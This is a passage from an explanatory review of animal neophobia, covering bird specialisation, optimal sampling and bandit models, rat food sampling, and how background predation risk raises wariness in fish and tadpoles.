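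The shift from exploration to wariness also appears in birds that are not specialists. For *Differences in exploration behaviour in common ravens and carrion crows during development* (2015), Miller, Bugnyar and colleagues raised nine ravens and ten crows under the same conditions and repeatedly gave them new objects. Both species handled the objects more often at three to eight months old than at 14 to 18 months.

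Greenberg's original hypothesis assumed that young birds explore whatever is around them, so chance and their parents determine what becomes familiar. His later experiments cast doubt on this. Adult worm-eating warblers look for insects in dead, curled leaves, and the hand-raised young he tested preferred to explore such leaves. These young warblers ranked the test objects very similarly (a correlation of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement), whether they had grown up together or apart. Carolina chickadees, which feed in many ways, agreed closely within each group he raised (0.87) but much less between groups (0.42), which suggests that they learned their preferences from one another.

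The worm-eating warbler therefore seems to begin life with a bias towards its specialty, dead leaves. Later neophobia may help to maintain the specialisation, but it cannot be the only cause. Since the bias would lead even a bold warbler there, it is also unclear how much neophobia adds.

Birds sometimes prefer the unfamiliar. Winkler and Leisler's *Exploration and curiosity in birds* (1999) describes an experiment in which reed and marsh warblers grew up with either vertical or horizontal perches. When given a choice, they at first preferred the kind they had not grown up with, but once the test situation was familiar, they chose as wild birds do. Winkler and Leisler suggest that such an attraction to novelty could stop birds from becoming trapped in one habitat, which is almost the reverse of the role Greenberg gives to early experience.

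### Which causes which

If specialists are warier than generalists, there are at least three possible explanations. Greenberg's is that neophobia keeps birds specialised by preventing them from discovering alternatives.

Another possibility is that birds specialise for other reasons, and natural selection then favours wariness because new things offer a specialist little. In the berry example, a bird should eat if fewer than about 2% of strange berries are harmful. If a specialist's bill can barely handle the berries, so that a safe one is worth only 0.1 units to it instead of 1, its threshold drops to 0.2%. Winkler and Leisler make a similar point about information, which has no value to a bird whose surroundings never change. This explanation suits new foods better than new objects. The mealworms in the warbler tests were worth eating whatever stood beside them, so the explanation works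 there only if a bird has one general level of wariness that it applies even when the food itself is good.

The third possibility is that specialists are warier only because they meet fewer new things, and so have less chance to learn that most are harmless. The University of Exeter's announcement of the ManyBirds results, *Major new study discovers diet and migratory behaviour shape neophobia*, gives a similar explanation.

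Two experiments would separate these explanations:

| Explanation | Raise a specialist and a generalist species identically | Make adult specialists less wary, then follow their diet |
|---|---|---|
| Neophobia keeps birds specialised | Specialist is warier | Diet broadens |
| Novelty offers specialists little, so selection favours wariness | Specialist is warier | Diet hardly changes |
| Specialists merely meet fewer new things | No difference | Diet hardly changes |

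Greenberg's view combined the first two explanations. He thought that neophobia kept birds specialised and that selection would strengthen it in species with stable food supplies. But only the second experiment tests whether neophobia keeps birds specialised. The warbler and sparrow studies measured delays at feeders and in cages, not changes in diet. Greenberg cautioned that such delays can only rank species. A bird that takes 20 minutes to feed beside an object in a cage, where it has no other food, might never feed beside it in a forest.

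He did carry out the first experiment, and none of the three explanations fits the result. He raised song and swamp sparrows from the nest under identical conditions. As juveniles, the two species explored equally varied sets of objects, but as adults the song sparrows were much warier, the opposite of what he had found in wild birds.

Greenberg accepted that the result, if confirmed, would damage the simplest form of his hypothesis, because it suggests that different experience causes the differences in neophobia between wild birds, rather than the reverse. He also acknowledged that hand-rearing might have distorted the birds' behaviour, and proposed having each species raise the other's young.

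Mettke-Hofmann and colleagues take the sparrow results as a sign that genes and environment interact. Song sparrows might, for instance, inherit strong wariness but lose much of it in the wild as they meet many harmless new things. That would explain both results, but one pair of species is limited evidence.

### The generalist in a dangerous place

Many comparisons fit both Greenberg's view and the danger view. Winkler and Leisler report that reed warblers on the Asian mainland are specialists, while some of their island relatives eat crustaceans, lizards and geckos and are inquisitive and fearless. Greenberg's view would explain the island birds' boldness by their broader diets, and the danger view would explain it by the fact that islands often have fewer predators.

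Greenberg's view implies that a generalist living among many unfamiliar dangers should be bold, because boldness is how it came to use so many foods. The Dangerous Niche Hypothesis implies that it should be wary. The predictions are reversed for a specialist in a safe place.

Ravens are a good example of such a generalist. People have long persecuted them, and ravens often feed at carcasses where there are predators. Young ravens approach and handle all kinds of new objects, but by the time they are nearly adult they are extremely wary of new objects and foods, as the danger view predicts.

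Greenberg replied that ravens fit his account of development well. They explore widely when young, and their later wariness protects the broad range of habits they have acquired. But if adult neophobia can preserve a broad diet as well as a narrow one, strong neophobia no longer implies specialisation. To predict how specialised a species will be, a biologist would also need to know how widely its young explore. The woodpecker finches on Santa Cruz raise a similar difficulty, because Tebbich and Teschke found that the dry-zone birds were both warier and more flexible than the forest birds.

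The revised hypothesis can still be tested. If early exploration sets a raven's range and later wariness preserves it, a raven that meets only a few objects and foods in its first months should grow up with an unusually narrow diet. On the danger view, such an upbringing should narrow the bird's diet only if it also makes the bird more afraid.

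## The view that caution is part of efficient sampling

Most new things turn up more than once, so a bird that tries one learns something it can use in later encounters. The berry rule leaves this out because it assumes that a bird will never see the same kind of berry again. Sherratt and Voll (2022), in *On the strategic learning of signal associations*, point out that accepting something brings information and an uncertain payoff, while rejecting it brings a certain payoff and no information. On this view, neophobia is part of the wider problem of how much an animal should risk to gain information.

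### The exploration–exploitation trade-off

Classic foraging theory described an animal that knew how good each patch of food was and divided its time accordingly. Real animals have to keep collecting that information, as *Boldness predicts an individual's position along an exploration–exploitation foraging trade‐off* points out, and doing so takes time away from feeding. Exploration means trying an uncertain option to learn about it, and exploitation means using the best option already known. Mathematicians call the problem of choosing between them a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler who faces several machines with unknown payouts must decide how long to keep trying them all before settling on one.

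Suppose one perch in an aviary delivers a piece of food on 30% of hops, and a second perch, which the bird has never tried, is equally likely to deliver on 10% or on 40%. The untried perch delivers on 25% of hops on average, so a bird with one hop left should stay on the familiar one. A bird with 100 hops left should try the new one. In ten hops there, it gets half a piece less on average than it would on the familiar perch. If ten hops are enough to tell which kind of perch it is, the bird has a 50% chance of averaging 9 extra pieces over the remaining 90 hops, so its expected gain is 4.5 pieces.

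Krebs, Kacelnik and Taylor (1978), in *Test of Optimal Sampling by Foraging Great Tits*, gave captive great tits a choice between two perches. Hopping on either perch sometimes produced food, but one did so more often. The birds tried both at first and then kept almost entirely to the better one. They took longer to settle when the two perches produced food at similar rates, which is sensible because similar rates are harder to tell apart.

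The experiment is good evidence that birds can balance learning against feeding. But neither perch could hurt them, so it doesn't show whether they would do as well if the untried perch might have given them a shock.

Biologists can also use sampling to defend the theory against results it did not predict. Krebs, Erichsen and colleagues (1977), in *Optimal prey selection in the Great Tit*, offered great tits profitable and unprofitable pieces of mealworm on a moving belt. The theory predicted that the birds would abruptly start ignoring the unprofitable pieces once the profitable ones were common enough. The change was gradual instead, and the researchers suggested that the birds were spending time on sampling. They may be right, but Wynne (1986), in *Foraging in the Barbary Dove*, objected that allowing for animals' need to gather knowledge makes it too easy to call whatever they do optimal.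 Wynne's own doves had to divide their time between two sources that supplied food at different rates. In one experiment, which ran for about five months, their behaviour did not match the predictions at all. In another, they spent longer at the better source, as predicted, but stayed too long at the worse one, which the best strategy called for visiting only very briefly.

People do not follow the exact solution either. Sherratt and Voll repeatedly showed 135 volunteers four easily distinguished types of signaller, some profitable to accept in the long run and some not. The volunteers dealt well with the clear cases. When a type was only slightly profitable or unprofitable, the mathematically best strategy described their choices less well than simple rules under which people are more likely to choose an option as its estimated payoff rises.

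### How repeated encounters change the rule

The single-encounter rule tells a bird to approach only if p is below B/(B + L). Now let the bird expect N encounters with the same kind of thing, including the first, and suppose that one full trial reveals the truth and that the bird survives the harm. If the thing is harmful, the bird loses L once and avoids it from then on. If it is safe, the bird gains B every time. Trying it pays on average when

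(1 − p)NB > pL, that is, when p < NB / (NB + L).

With the earlier figures, a gain of 1 and a loss of 50, the threshold rises quickly with the number of encounters.

| Encounters expected | Highest probability of harm at which a trial pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 17% |
| 50 | 50% |
| 100 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 95% |

Suppose a new kind of berry has a 20% chance of being harmful, and a bird gains 1 unit from eating a safe berry and loses 50 from eating a harmful one. A bird that will encounter the berry only once loses 9.2 units on average by eating it. A bird that will encounter it 100 times gains 70 on average by trying it, because it can keep eating the berry if it is safe and stop after one if it is harmful. The second bird should therefore eat the first berry, despite the average loss of 9.2 on that meal. If it followed the rule that suits a single encounter, it would fall into a learning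 trap, refusing every berry and never discovering its mistake.

Repeated encounters can even favour optimism. Berger-Tal and Avgar (2012), in *The Glass is Half-Full*, modelled a forager that remembers where it has found food. A forager that overestimated the quality of its surroundings did better than one with accurate expectations, because it explored more. Error management theorists have used a similar argument, that some errors do more harm than others, to claim that selection favours exaggerated fear. Which bias selection favours depends on how much exploring can hurt the animal and how long it can use what it learns.

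The gain B is the amount by which the new food improves on what the bird would otherwise eat, so plentiful alternatives reduce it. Honma, Takakura and Nishida (2008), in *Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry*, simulated 5,000 predators that learned the value of an unpleasant kind of prey and attacked it only when their estimate at least matched the value of their other food. The predators nearly stopped attacking this prey when the other food was good, but kept attacking it when the other food was poor.

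### Short lives, changing habitats and lethal dangers

N is the number of encounters still to come, so it falls as an animal ages. At a risk of 20%, a bird with ten encounters left should refuse, while one with 50 left should accept. In *Exploration-exploitation models and the evolution of animal signals*, Sherratt argues that this is why young animals are usually more willing than old ones to approach new objects.

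The explanation fits the young ravens that handle almost anything, but fits songbirds less well. Songbirds become wary within weeks of leaving the nest, when nearly all their lives are still ahead of them, so N has hardly changed. More likely, B has fallen because a bird that already knows several good foods gains less from another, or L has risen because its parents no longer protect it.

A changing habitat reduces the value of testing a food, because what a bird learns is useful only until the food changes or disappears. If that typically happens after ten encounters, N is 10 even for a bird that will live for years, and the threshold is 17%. But change also gives the bird more reason to test again, because its old knowledge goes out of date. Skelhorn, Halpin and Rowe (2016), in *Learning about aposematic prey*, stress this second effect and suggest that predators in changing environments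 may have more to gain from gathering information. I expect both effects to matter, so a bird should test a food once in a stable habitat, test it again from time to time in a moderately changeable one, and not test it at all where everything changes between encounters.

Great tits track changes in their prey, but with a delay. When Getty and Krebs varied the mix of prey unpredictably in *Lagging partial preference for cryptic prey*, the birds adjusted their attacks in the right direction, but their behaviour suited the average conditions of the past several hours, reaching back into the previous day. Forgetting may also help animals track changes. In a simulation by Honma and colleagues, predators gradually forgot that a prey was unpleasant, and so attacked it again now and then. A forgetful animal would notice if a bad food had become good, though forgetting need not have evolved for this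 purpose.

When the harm is lethal, the bird loses everything it would have gained from its other food for the rest of its life. If it gains w units from that food between one encounter and the next, and N encounters remain, then L is N × w. N cancels out of the rule, so approaching is worthwhile only when p is below B/(B + w). A bird that gains 20 units between encounters has a threshold of 1 in 21, or about 5%, whether it expects ten encounters or 1,000. Expecting more encounters therefore justifies a higher risk of sickness but not a higher risk of death.

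### Sherratt's model of unfamiliar prey

A predator seldom learns everything about an unfamiliar prey species from one trial, because members of the species can differ in how toxic they are. Sherratt (2011), in *The Optimal Sampling Strategy for Unfamiliar Prey*, modelled the predator's choice as a bandit problem with two options, attacking the prey or leaving it alone. The predator starts with a rough belief about how likely the prey is to be toxic and updates it by Bayes' rule after each attack. It also uses how often the prey turns up to estimate how likely it is to meet that prey again. Sherratt found the best strategy by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last possible encounter.

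Suppose a bird considers every proportion of toxic caterpillars equally likely, from none to all, and gains 1 unit from a good caterpillar and loses 1.5 from a toxic one. The first caterpillar is as likely to be toxic as not, so attacking it loses 0.25 units on average. If it turns out to be good, the chance that the next is good rises from a half to two-thirds, and a second attack is worthwhile. If it is toxic, the chance falls to a third. Calculating backwards from the last encounter shows that a bird that expects two encounters still loses 0.17 on average by attacking the first caterpillar, and one that expects three loses 0.04. A bird that expects four gains 0.08 and should attack.

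The same bird should also be more persistent with common prey. After one toxic caterpillar, it should give up if 16 or fewer encounters remain, but if it expects hundreds more, it should try again in case the first was unusual.

The model's two main predictions are that predators should refuse unfamiliar prey that they expect to meet rarely, and should attack more of a common unpalatable prey before rejecting it. The danger view gives no reason to expect either, since rare and common prey may be equally likely to be toxic and equally harmful. Fritz Müller proposed in 1879 that predators kill a fixed number of each unpalatable species while they learn. Aubier and Sherratt (2015), in *Diversity in Müllerian mimicry*, note that this rule lacks empirical support, whereas the number varies under the optimal strategy, which produces neophobia in some conditions.

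Sherratt cites as support the finding that predators attack more of an unfamiliar, unpalatable prey when it is common. This is encouraging but not decisive, because a slow-acting toxin could produce the same pattern. A bird surrounded by toxic caterpillars will eat more of them before it feels ill, regardless of how many it expects to meet later.

The model also requires a starting belief, even for a bird that has never seen the prey. McNamara, Green and Olsson suggest two sources for this belief, the animal's own earlier sampling and its ancestors' adaptation to their surroundings. A starting belief is hard to measure, and a biologist could make many patterns of attack look optimal by choosing a suitable one.

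Experiments on starlings support part of this view. In work that Skelhorn and colleagues review, starlings learned which mealworms contained a toxin and ate fewer of them, but did not give them up entirely. They ate more of the toxic mealworms when their fat reserves were low, the air was colder, their other food was less nutritious, or the toxic mealworms were more nutritious. They ate fewer when they already had more toxin in their bodies, or when the amount of toxin varied unpredictably among mealworms. These birds weighed harm against benefit after they had learned about the prey, but the experiments don't establish whether they also chose how much to learn. Skelhorn and colleagues say there are too few data to tell whether predators use the rules in such models.

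A gradual fall in attacks has two possible explanations. A predator may be slow to connect a colour with a toxin, or it may have learned the connection but still attack to find out more. The grackles in *Behavioral flexibility and problem solving in an invasive bird* had to learn that food was in a gold tube and not a silver one. One bird chose wrongly on its first trial and correctly on every trial after that, while most of the others improved gradually. Their gradual improvement could reflect either a shift from exploration to exploitation or slow learning.

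### Small doses

Often an animal can taste a new food instead of choosing between a full trial and none, as assumed so far. Suppose the food is 80% likely to be harmful and the animal expects to meet it 100 times, with a gain of 1 unit per safe meal and a loss of 50 from a harmful one, as before. A full trial has a 20% chance of bringing 100 units and an 80% chance of losing 50, so it loses 20 units on average. A taste of a tenth of a meal loses only 5 units if the food is harmful. If the food is safe, the animal gains a tenth of a unit now and 99 units from later meals. The taste therefore gains about 16 units on average (0.2 × 99.1 − 0.8 × 5). A taste of this size is worthwhile on average until the probability of harm reaches about 95%.

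Under these assumptions, the best taste is the smallest one that still reveals the truth about the food. An animal that hesitates and then takes only a tiny taste can look extremely cautious but still be very willing to try new food.

The calculation assumes that harm is proportional to the dose and that a small dose is as informative as a large one. The first assumption fails for poisons that can kill in tiny amounts and for all-or-nothing dangers such as snares. The second fails when a small dose of poison has no ill effect. If a taste reveals a harmful food only half the time, an animal that went straight from a symptomless taste to full meals would lose about 4 units on average instead of gaining 16. It would do better to taste again or to increase its meals gradually.

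Birds can sample prey cautiously by taking it in the bill, tasting it and dropping it. *Avian predators taste reject mimetic prey in relation to their signal reliability* reports an experiment in which defended prey and harmless mimics had the same colour. The birds rejected prey by taste most often when 40% or 60% of these prey were mimics, and least often when mimics were very rare or very common. Colour was a poor guide in the middle of the range, where tasting is most useful. The number of prey the birds attacked overall did not explain the pattern.

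### Learning by waiting

An animal can also gather information by keeping its distance. *The optimal time to approach an unfamiliar object* (Sherratt, Dewan and Skelhorn, 2023) describes an observer that judges an object less likely to be dangerous the longer the object goes without attacking, until approaching becomes worthwhile.

Suppose that 10% of strange objects are dangerous, and that a dangerous one has a 50% chance of revealing itself in any given minute. The odds of danger start at 1 to 9, and each quiet minute halves them. If a bird gains 1 by approaching a safe object and loses 50 by approaching a dangerous one, it should approach once the odds fall below 1 to 50. After two minutes they are 1 to 36, and after three they are 1 to 72, so, leaving aside what the bird loses by waiting, it should approach during the third minute. If it remembers the object, it can approach immediately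 next time. This kind of learning would produce habituation, which looks like fading fear.

Sherratt and colleagues fitted their model to published data on chicks deciding when to attack artificial caterpillars with zero, one or two snake-like features. In the model, the initial delay before attacking depends on how dangerous the animal expects the object to be, and the speed of habituation also depends on how sure the animal is of that expectation. This would explain why animals get used to mildly alarming things faster than to very alarming ones. Because the data already existed, the fit shows only that the model can account for them.

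On this view, an animal that delays for a long time in a novel object test may be gathering information. Greenberg's chestnut-sided warblers did not use their extra time to explore the strange objects, but a bird can learn from an object's stillness without going near it. But waiting helps only against dangers that become apparent while the animal watches. A trap does nothing until an animal touches it, so a rat that watches one for an hour learns almost nothing about whether it is safe.

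### How rats try new food

The classic evidence on cautious sampling comes from rats, partly because people have long tried to poison them. The zoologist Anthony Barnett found that wild rats avoided unfamiliar food, and even familiar food in an unfamiliar container, sometimes for days. They ate only small amounts at first, then more over the following days if they suffered no ill effects. Laboratory rats hesitated much less. Caution makes particular sense for rats because they cannot vomit up a poison they have swallowed.

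A small first meal helps only if the rat can connect a later illness with it. In 1966 the psychologists John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water from a spout that set off a light and a click whenever they drank. The researchers then made some rats ill and gave others electric shocks. Afterwards, the rats that had been ill avoided only the flavour, while those that had been shocked avoided only the light and click. Garcia and other colleagues found that rats could learn to avoid a taste even when the illness came more than an hour later, although most learning requires the consequence to follow within seconds.

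A rat that falls ill after eating several foods must also work out which one made it sick. Revusky and Bedarf (1967) fed rats a familiar food and a new one before making them ill, and the rats mainly avoided the new one afterward. That is a sensible guess, since the familiar food had done no harm before.

Rats also seem to learn that a food is safe. Kalat and Rozin (1973) let some rats drink a new flavour once, half an hour before poisoning them, and gave others an additional drink of it several hours earlier. The second group avoided the flavour less despite having tasted it more, apparently because nothing bad had happened in the hours after the first drink. This is close to what the sampling theory requires, which is that an animal takes a small dose, waits, and changes its belief about the food if nothing happens.

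The evidence is weaker that rats arrange their meals to learn as much as possible. A rat that eats two new foods together and falls ill cannot tell which one was responsible, so it should try one at a time and leave a gap between them. Paul Rozin reported in 1969 that vitamin-deficient rats offered several foods tended to eat them in separate meals, which would help them discover which food made them better. But Beck, Hitchcock and Galef (1988) offered wild rats several unfamiliar foods at once and found no good evidence that the rats sampled them in a way that would make the cause of an illness easy to identify.

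Rats may therefore protect themselves in a simpler way. Wariness makes the first meal small, and taste aversion stops the rat from eating a second meal of anything that made it ill. This achieves much of what deliberate sampling would, though the rat sometimes rejects a safe food that it happened to eat alongside a harmful one. A small first meal is also poor evidence of a sampling strategy, because a rat that was merely frightened would eat little too.

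### Learning from other animals' meals

The safest way for an animal to learn about something new is from another animal that has already taken the risk. Bennett Galef and Mertice Clark (1971) gave colonies of wild rats two foods and poisoned one until the adults avoided it. Pups born in these colonies ate only the food that the adults ate, even though the other food no longer contained poison. They continued to eat only that food for days after the researchers moved them away from the adults.

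Galef and Wigmore (1983) found that a rat can pick up a food preference from another rat without seeing it eat. One rat ate food flavoured with cocoa or cinnamon, then met a second rat with no food present. The second rat later preferred the flavour the first had eaten. Later work traced the effect to the smell of the food together with carbon disulphide, a substance in rats' breath.

Such a clue can change the right decision. The food that is 80% likely to be harmful has odds of harm of 4 to 1. If a rat is ten times as likely to smell a food on a companion's breath when the food is safe as when it is harmful, smelling it there reduces the odds to 0.4 to 1, a probability of about 29%. That is well below the 67% threshold for 100 encounters, so even a full meal would now do more good than harm on average. Other animals use similar information. *Ravens (Corvus corax) use conspecifics and heterospecifics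 to navigate risky foraging scenarios* describes ravens that rely on other species as well as on one another when feeding is risky.

Rats also sample less efficiently than they could, because they do not treat a sick companion as a warning about food. When Galef and colleagues made rats ill after they had eaten a new food and then let healthy rats meet them, the healthy rats came to prefer that food. This matters less in the wild than it might seem, because a rat that dies of a fast poison does not return to the nest with the smell on its breath. But slow poisons such as the anticoagulants introduced around 1950 take days to make a rat ill, so a rat that has eaten the bait can return to its companions looking healthy and smelling of it.

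## The view that caution is set by experience

An animal that judges unfamiliar things by their risk needs to estimate how often such things are harmful, and recent events can help it do so. If predators have attacked often in the past few days, an unfamiliar smell is more likely to come from a predator. Biologists use the term "background risk" for the general level of danger an animal has recently experienced, whatever its source. On the view that experience sets caution, a rise in background risk triggers neophobia and a quiet period ends it. Two animals of the same species may then differ in caution only because one has recently faced more danger.

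### Four days of alarm

When a predator bites a fish, the damaged skin releases chemicals into the water, and other fish of the same species that smell them freeze, hide or sink to the bottom. Many tadpoles react similarly to chemicals from injured tadpoles. These alarm cues let researchers make a tank seem dangerous without putting a predator in it.

In 2013 Grant Brown, Maud Ferrari and colleagues added alarm cues several times a day for four days to water holding young convict cichlids, which are small fish from Central America, or wood frog tadpoles. *Living in a risky world*, a later study of coral reef fish, reports that these animals then took fright at any new chemical cue, while animals from a low-risk group did not react to new cues. Tests on animals that have lived safely in a laboratory can therefore miss neophobia that the same animals would show after a few dangerous days.

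Brown and colleagues also found that wild guppies from dangerous stretches of Trinidad's rivers were wary of unfamiliar cues and guppies from safer stretches were not, so the effect also occurs outside the laboratory. But the wild fish differed in ancestry as well as experience, so only the laboratory experiments show that experience alone can produce this wariness. When other researchers raised guppies from both kinds of stream under the same conditions, they found no significant evidence that the difference in how much the fish explore is genetic. This suggests that experience causes the difference but does not prove it.

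Zebrafish are a harder test, because laboratory strains have lived without predators for many generations. Thapa, Salahinejad and colleagues (2024), in *Background predation risk induces anxiety-like behaviour and predator neophobia in zebrafish*, injected alarm cues or plain water into the fishes' tanks three times a day for five days, at varying hours so the fish could not link danger to a time of day. A day later, they put 60 of the fish one at a time into an unfamiliar tank and filmed each for eight minutes. The fish that had smelled alarm cues swam less, stayed nearer the bottom and took longer to reach the top layer of water, all signs of fear in zebrafish.

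In a second experiment, 80 zebrafish had half an hour to settle into the new tank before the researchers added either plain water or water that rainbow trout had lived in. Fish from the high-risk group reacted fearfully to the trout odour but not to the plain water, while fish from the low-risk group reacted to neither. In both experiments, a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times. The number of fish overstates the evidence somewhat, because fish in the same tank are exposed to the same conditions, and there were only ten tanks in the first experiment and 14 in the second. Thapa and colleagues allowed for this by comparing tanks rather than individual fish.

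The two groups behaved alike just before the odour arrived, so the alarm cues had made the fish easier to frighten with something new without leaving them frightened all the time. Novelty may not have been the whole reason they reacted. Trout eat small fish, and something in their odour might suggest a predator even to a fish that has never met one, though in that case the fish acted on it only after a week of alarm cues. Experiments on young convict cichlids make this explanation less likely, because the cichlids became wary of unfamiliar sights as well as unfamiliar smells, whether the danger had been alarm cues or a model bird.

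The effect does not appear in every species. Tadpoles of the common spadefoot toad did not change their activity when exposed to alarm cues, and earlier exposure to predator cues did not strengthen their later responses. Since the tadpoles did not react to signs of an attack, they are unlikely to use those signs to set their level of caution.

### Why danger without a culprit makes animals wary of everything

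An alarm cue is evidence that a predator has struck nearby, but it doesn't indicate what the predator looks or smells like. A fish that smells the cue together with a particular odour can learn to fear that odour, but the cue alone gives it nothing specific to avoid. *Embryonic background risk promotes the survival of tadpoles facing surface predators* describes repeated exposure to the cue alone as producing a general fear of new things instead of recognition of one predator.

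A Bayesian example shows why this is reasonable. Suppose a fish has a 10% chance of living in a dangerous pool, where 20% of unfamiliar smells come from a predator, and otherwise lives in a safe pool, where 1% do. On any given day, it has a 60% chance of smelling an injured neighbour in the dangerous pool and a 10% chance in the safe one. Before the fish has smelled this alarm cue, an unfamiliar smell has a 2.9% chance of coming from a predator. That chance rises to 8.6% after one day with the cue, 16% after two and 19% after three. If hiding is worthwhile whenever the chance exceeds 5%, one day with the cue should make the fish hide from unfamiliar smells in general, although it has learned nothing about any particular one.

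The fish need not do the calculation. A simple tendency to startle more easily after smelling injured neighbours would produce roughly the same behaviour.

The division between specific and general fear is not perfectly sharp. Rainbow darters, small North American fish, smelled an alarm cue once, together with an unfamiliar odour. Two days later they feared both that odour and another new one that had never accompanied the cue.

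### Risk and uncertainty

Danger should not always increase neophobia, since predators that an animal recognises give it no reason to avoid unfamiliar things. Several biologists who work on guppies therefore argue that neophobia depends on uncertainty about danger, when the animal lacks the information to predict an attack. If one familiar predator often attacks at the same bend in a river, the river is risky but predictable. General wariness may be more useful in a river where attacks are less frequent but come from several species in different places.

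Guppies become more neophobic when there are more predators and, to a lesser extent, when there is a greater variety of them. Ferrari, Feyten and colleagues (2019), in *Who's where?*, studied how guppies lose this response and found that they stay wary for longer when danger is unpredictable in space than when it always comes from the same place. Demers, Chivers and colleagues (2020), in *Unpredictable risk enhances induced neophobia in northern red-bellied dace*, reported that unpredictable danger also strengthens neophobia in a small North American freshwater fish. These experiments test the effect of uncertainty directly because the researchers changed the predictability of the danger themselves.

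Natural conditions can also limit the information an animal gets. Fast water dilutes smells, and a rough stream bed blocks the view. Feyten, Ramnarine and Brown (2023), in *Microhabitat conditions drive uncertainty of risk and shape neophobic responses*, tested whether such conditions affect wild guppies in 42 pools in Trinidad, 27 in the Lopinot River and 15 in the Acono River. Both rivers have many predators, so the fish in every pool faced high danger.

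The researchers lowered a brightly painted, 3D-printed model of a carp-like fish into each pool and timed how long a guppy took to turn towards it and approach by at least a body length. Guppies do this to inspect a possible predator. In a separate test, the researchers placed a white plastic box in the water, with food at the back, and timed how long a guppy took to swim in. Each test lasted at most five minutes.

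Guppies were slower to inspect the model in pools with fast water and rough beds, as the uncertainty view predicts. This matches the earlier table of bell curves, where poorer cues led to more avoidance. But these pools were also narrower and shallower, and the analysis combined all four features into one measure, so it cannot separate the effect of fast water from that of shallow water. Feyten and colleagues had expected guppies to be warier in larger pools, but found the reverse. They suggest that a small, shallow pool leaves less room to escape and exposes guppies to fishing spiders and bats. If so, danger rather than uncertainty may explain part of the result.

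The pattern was different for the plastic box, which guppies entered sooner where the bed was a varied mixture of sand, stones and leaf litter. The researchers had thought that variety might make danger harder to predict, or might provide landmarks that help fish learn where danger lies. The result fits the second idea, but the opposite result would have fitted the first. In about a fifth of the pools, no guppy entered the box, and none of the measurements predicted which pools these would be.

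The study also did not count the guppies in each pool. Guppies are less wary when their companions are calm, so crowding, rather than water or stones, might make the fish in some pools bolder. The pools are good evidence that neophobia varies over short distances within a dangerous river, but weaker evidence that uncertainty causes the variation. Feyten and Brown have proposed breaking predictability into its parts, which would help here, because a fish may know where attacks happen but not when they will come or which animal will make them.

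### Tadpoles that grew up with dragonflies

Most of these experiments simulated danger with chemicals from a syringe. McPherson, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Predation risk shapes among- and within-individual variation in behavior*, studied animals that had grown up with real predators. On a small river island in French Guiana, male poison frogs carry their tadpoles to water, including artificial pools that biologists have set out. Dragonfly larvae, which eat tadpoles, had colonised some of the pools.

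The researchers tested 48 tadpoles from pools with dragonfly larvae and 169 from pools without. On each of four days, they filmed every tadpole for ten minutes in an unfamiliar dish to see how far it swam. They also put it in a half-covered dish and timed how long it took to come out from under the cover. Tadpoles from the dragonfly pools swam less and, on the first trial, emerged later. Each one's emergence time was also harder to predict from day to day, which might make the tadpole harder for a predator to catch.

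These differences run in the same direction as those in the cichlid and zebrafish experiments. But the researchers did not assign the tadpoles to pools, and the pools differed in other ways. Those with dragonfly larvae held an average of 6.5 tadpoles, compared with 54 in the others. Dragonfly larvae may also have eaten the most active tadpoles and left the cautious ones for the researchers to test. In that case, selection within the pool would explain the difference without any individual having changed. But the survivors differed from one another more than the unexposed tadpoles did, which one would not expect if predators had simply removed one type.

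The study does not isolate the effect of novelty either. A tadpole that has learned to keep still because of dragonflies would swim less in any dish, even a familiar one. A fair comparison would also test the same tadpoles in a dish they know, just as the novel object test needs a trial with the plain bowl.

### How wariness fades

A frightened animal can become less wary by getting used to one particular new thing or by becoming less fearful of new things in general.

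Animals can quickly get used to one new thing. Ferrari and colleagues found that guppies stopped responding to a new odour after meeting it once a day for three days without harm. They call the idea behind this the uncertainty hypothesis, which holds that the response to a cue should disappear once the animal has learned what the cue means.

Some habituation happens within minutes. The low-risk zebrafish swam farther in the second four minutes in the new tank than in the first four, but the high-risk fish did not. Both groups spent less time at the bottom as the trial went on, so the high-risk fish had relaxed by one measure but not the other. After the trout odour arrived, high-risk fish swam more in the last three minutes than in the first three, but stayed near the bottom throughout. Thapa and colleagues point out that quick habituation would help a fish feed in a safe place but could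 get it killed in a dangerous one.

The general state takes longer to fade. In the two-pool calculation, a quiet day is weaker evidence of safety than an alarming day is of danger, because 40% of days in a dangerous pool are also quiet. A fish that should start hiding after one alarming day should stop after two quiet ones. After three alarming days in a row, it should keep hiding until the sixth quiet day.

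*The propensity for re-triggered predation fear in a prey fish* reports an experiment on guppies that compared repeated mild threats with one intense threat. Both made the fish neophobic, while one mild threat did not. The neophobia from repeated threats was still present eight days later, but the neophobia from the intense threat had faded by then. A single mild threat on the seventh day brought it back. The same mild threat had no such effect on fish without that history, so the earlier fear had left some trace. One explanation is that the fishes' estimate of the danger had fallen below the level at which they react, but was still higher than before the intense threat.

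How long neophobia lasts also depends on age. *Risk-induced neophobia is constrained by ontogeny in juvenile convict cichlids* (2016) reports an experiment that exposed cichlids to high or low risk at three stages of life and then tested their response to trout odour.

| Stage at exposure | Response one day later | Response 21 days later |
|---|---|---|
| Eggs and newly hatched young | Not tested at this stage | Wary |
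| Juveniles, about 18 mm long | Wary | Not wary |
| Adults, about 50 mm long | No evidence of wariness | – |

Danger early in life therefore had the longest effect, and danger in adulthood had none. An adult has a lifetime of evidence about its surroundings, so a few bad days should change its estimate of danger less. But this cannot be a general rule, since the zebrafish of Thapa and colleagues were year-old adults and became strongly neophobic after five days. These zebrafish had known only a safe laboratory, and perhaps an animal with such a uniform past reacts more strongly to a sudden change. The two species may also simply differ.

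Individuals of the same age also lose their wariness at different rates, and biologists call consistent differences of this kind personality. Among the tadpoles from the dragonfly pools, the shyest, which moved least on the first day, changed least over the four days of testing. Tadpoles from the safe pools showed no such link. McPherson and colleagues had predicted that tadpoles from dangerous pools would adjust less to repeated testing, because an animal that wrongly gets used to a threat risks being eaten.

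### Neophobia as generalised fear

None of these experiments shows what the animal is afraid of. Dorfman and colleagues proposed an unusual model in 2026, in which animals never fear novelty itself. They argue that nothing is wholly new to an animal, and compare new things to Rorschach inkblots, meaningless shapes that people nevertheless see as faces or moths. In their account, the brain immediately places a new thing among past experiences by resemblance, and the animal is afraid if the thing is similar enough to something it already fears.

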